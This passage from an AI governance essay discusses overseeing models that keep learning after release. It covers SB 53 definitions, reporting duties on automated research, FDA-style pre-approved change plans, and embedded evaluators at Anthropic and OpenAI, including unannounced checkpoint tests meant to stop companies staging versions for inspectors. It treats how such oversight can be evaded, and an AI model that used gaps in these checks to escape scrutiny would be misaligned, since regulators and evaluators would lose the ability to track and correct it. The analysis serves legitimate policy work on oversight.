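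He is right about the moment before release, but a law can allow for change. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, beginning by 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a related case for transparency laws, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. Waiting is also risky because an intelligence explosion would leave little time to legislate. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. Regular inspections would fit this approach, with an extra one whenever a model had changed by more than an agreed amount.

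Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider standardised reporting to governments and outside auditors. They argue that existing rules either cover internal research poorly or don't specify what to measure. Companies would report figures on the pace and automation of research, how they decide to use a research system more widely, where AI influences high-stakes decisions, who oversees it and what has gone wrong. Outside evaluators could test systems before internal use. The strictest duties would fall on companies whose AI leads in research ability or passes some threshold. Governments could also limit how much capabilities may rise within a given period.

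The weakness of this plan is that most of its indicators describe research. If a company improved its model mainly through customers' work, the share of research done by AI could stay level while the model became much more capable. Testing before internal use would similarly miss what a system learns afterwards. Companies could fill much of the gap by also reporting how they train the model after release. A limit on the pace of progress would apply to both loops, but regulators would need a measure of capability that companies couldn't easily game.

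Reed believes that policy's focus on internal use and automated research may be misplaced, because AI will need real-world experience to master most jobs. Chan and colleagues partly agree. They expect that fields such as biology may depend on slow, expensive feedback from the real world, while agents doing AI research get quick results on a computer. But a system could be dangerous without mastering fields like biology.

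Reed's forecast that AI companies may take over whole industries gives regulators another reason to watch internal use. Suppose an AI company opened an accounting firm and used its model to prepare clients' accounts, without giving the clients access to the model. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, so the firm's work might count as internal use even if it had a million clients. The model could learn from all of their books without ever being released. The EU Act would be more likely to apply, since the model would be essential to a service for others.

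### Approving a plan for future changes

Under US medical-device rules, for example, the FDA can approve changes to a device before they happen. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for this in 2022. Once the FDA has authorised a manufacturer's plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application.

Under the FDA's guidance, a manufacturer's plan should cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer must describe how it will retrain and test the model, whether people or software will make the changes, and whether every device will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own site. This last distinction is the same as the one between a shared model and private forks. The device must keep its intended use, and the manufacturer can't release an update under the plan if it fails the planned tests.

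A plan for Tillbrook could allow the bookkeeper to learn new ways of classifying invoices, as long as accountants recheck a fixed sample and errors stay below a set rate. It could require a new review before the bookkeeper files tax returns on its own. This would be workable because bookkeeping is a fairly narrow use. Nobody could write a complete list of permitted lessons for a general-purpose model, so a plan for one would have to regulate the learning process instead. It could specify what types of data the company may use, how much the model may change between full tests, and which results would stop the learning. Wilf-Townsend also expects that regulators may want to control how developers allow their models to change.

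California could try a modest version without a new law. Large developers already have to explain how they decide that a model is substantially modified, and they could publish such limits as their explanation. The important difference is that the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan first, whereas SB 53 lets the developer write its own.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A plan is useful only if somebody checks that the company follows it. Chan and colleagues point to banking and nuclear power, where regulators supervise companies closely and some inspectors work on site. Two AI companies have recently begun something similar by agreement.

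Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff now have access much like that of employees. The company compares them to examiners who work inside a bank. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

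These arrangements suit both loops better than a test at release, because an evaluator who stays can follow changes as they happen. They are weaker than bank supervision because the evaluators can only report and persuade, whereas a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change its practices. OpenAI's agreements cover the deployment loop only if they apply to training after release.

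To assess a merge pipeline, an evaluator would need the provenance records for every merge, including those the company rejected. The evaluator would also need to test any stored checkpoint it chooses, without warning and with private questions. Otherwise the company could prepare the versions it expected to show. If the company's own AI researchers contribute sessions, the records should list those sessions separately, because they connect learning in deployment with automated AI research.

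Customers' privacy is a harder obstacle. An AI company can open its own files to METR, but it may have promised customers such as banks and hospitals that nobody outside the company will read their sessions. The company could write access for evaluators into new contracts, or let evaluators run searches on its computers and take away only counts. Counts would show how often a filter removed suspicious sessions, but an evaluator would still need to read some sessions to judge whether the filter was removing the right ones.

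Redactions and delays matter more when a model changes quickly. If OpenAI delayed a report by a month, customers might read about a model that was dozens of versions out of date. The company and its evaluators could agree in advance on a few figures that the evaluators may always publish immediately, such as the number of merges, how much the model has changed since its last full test, and how many updates the company has held back. These figures wouldn't reveal any customer's data or much about the training method, and regulators could use them to decide when to ask for more information.
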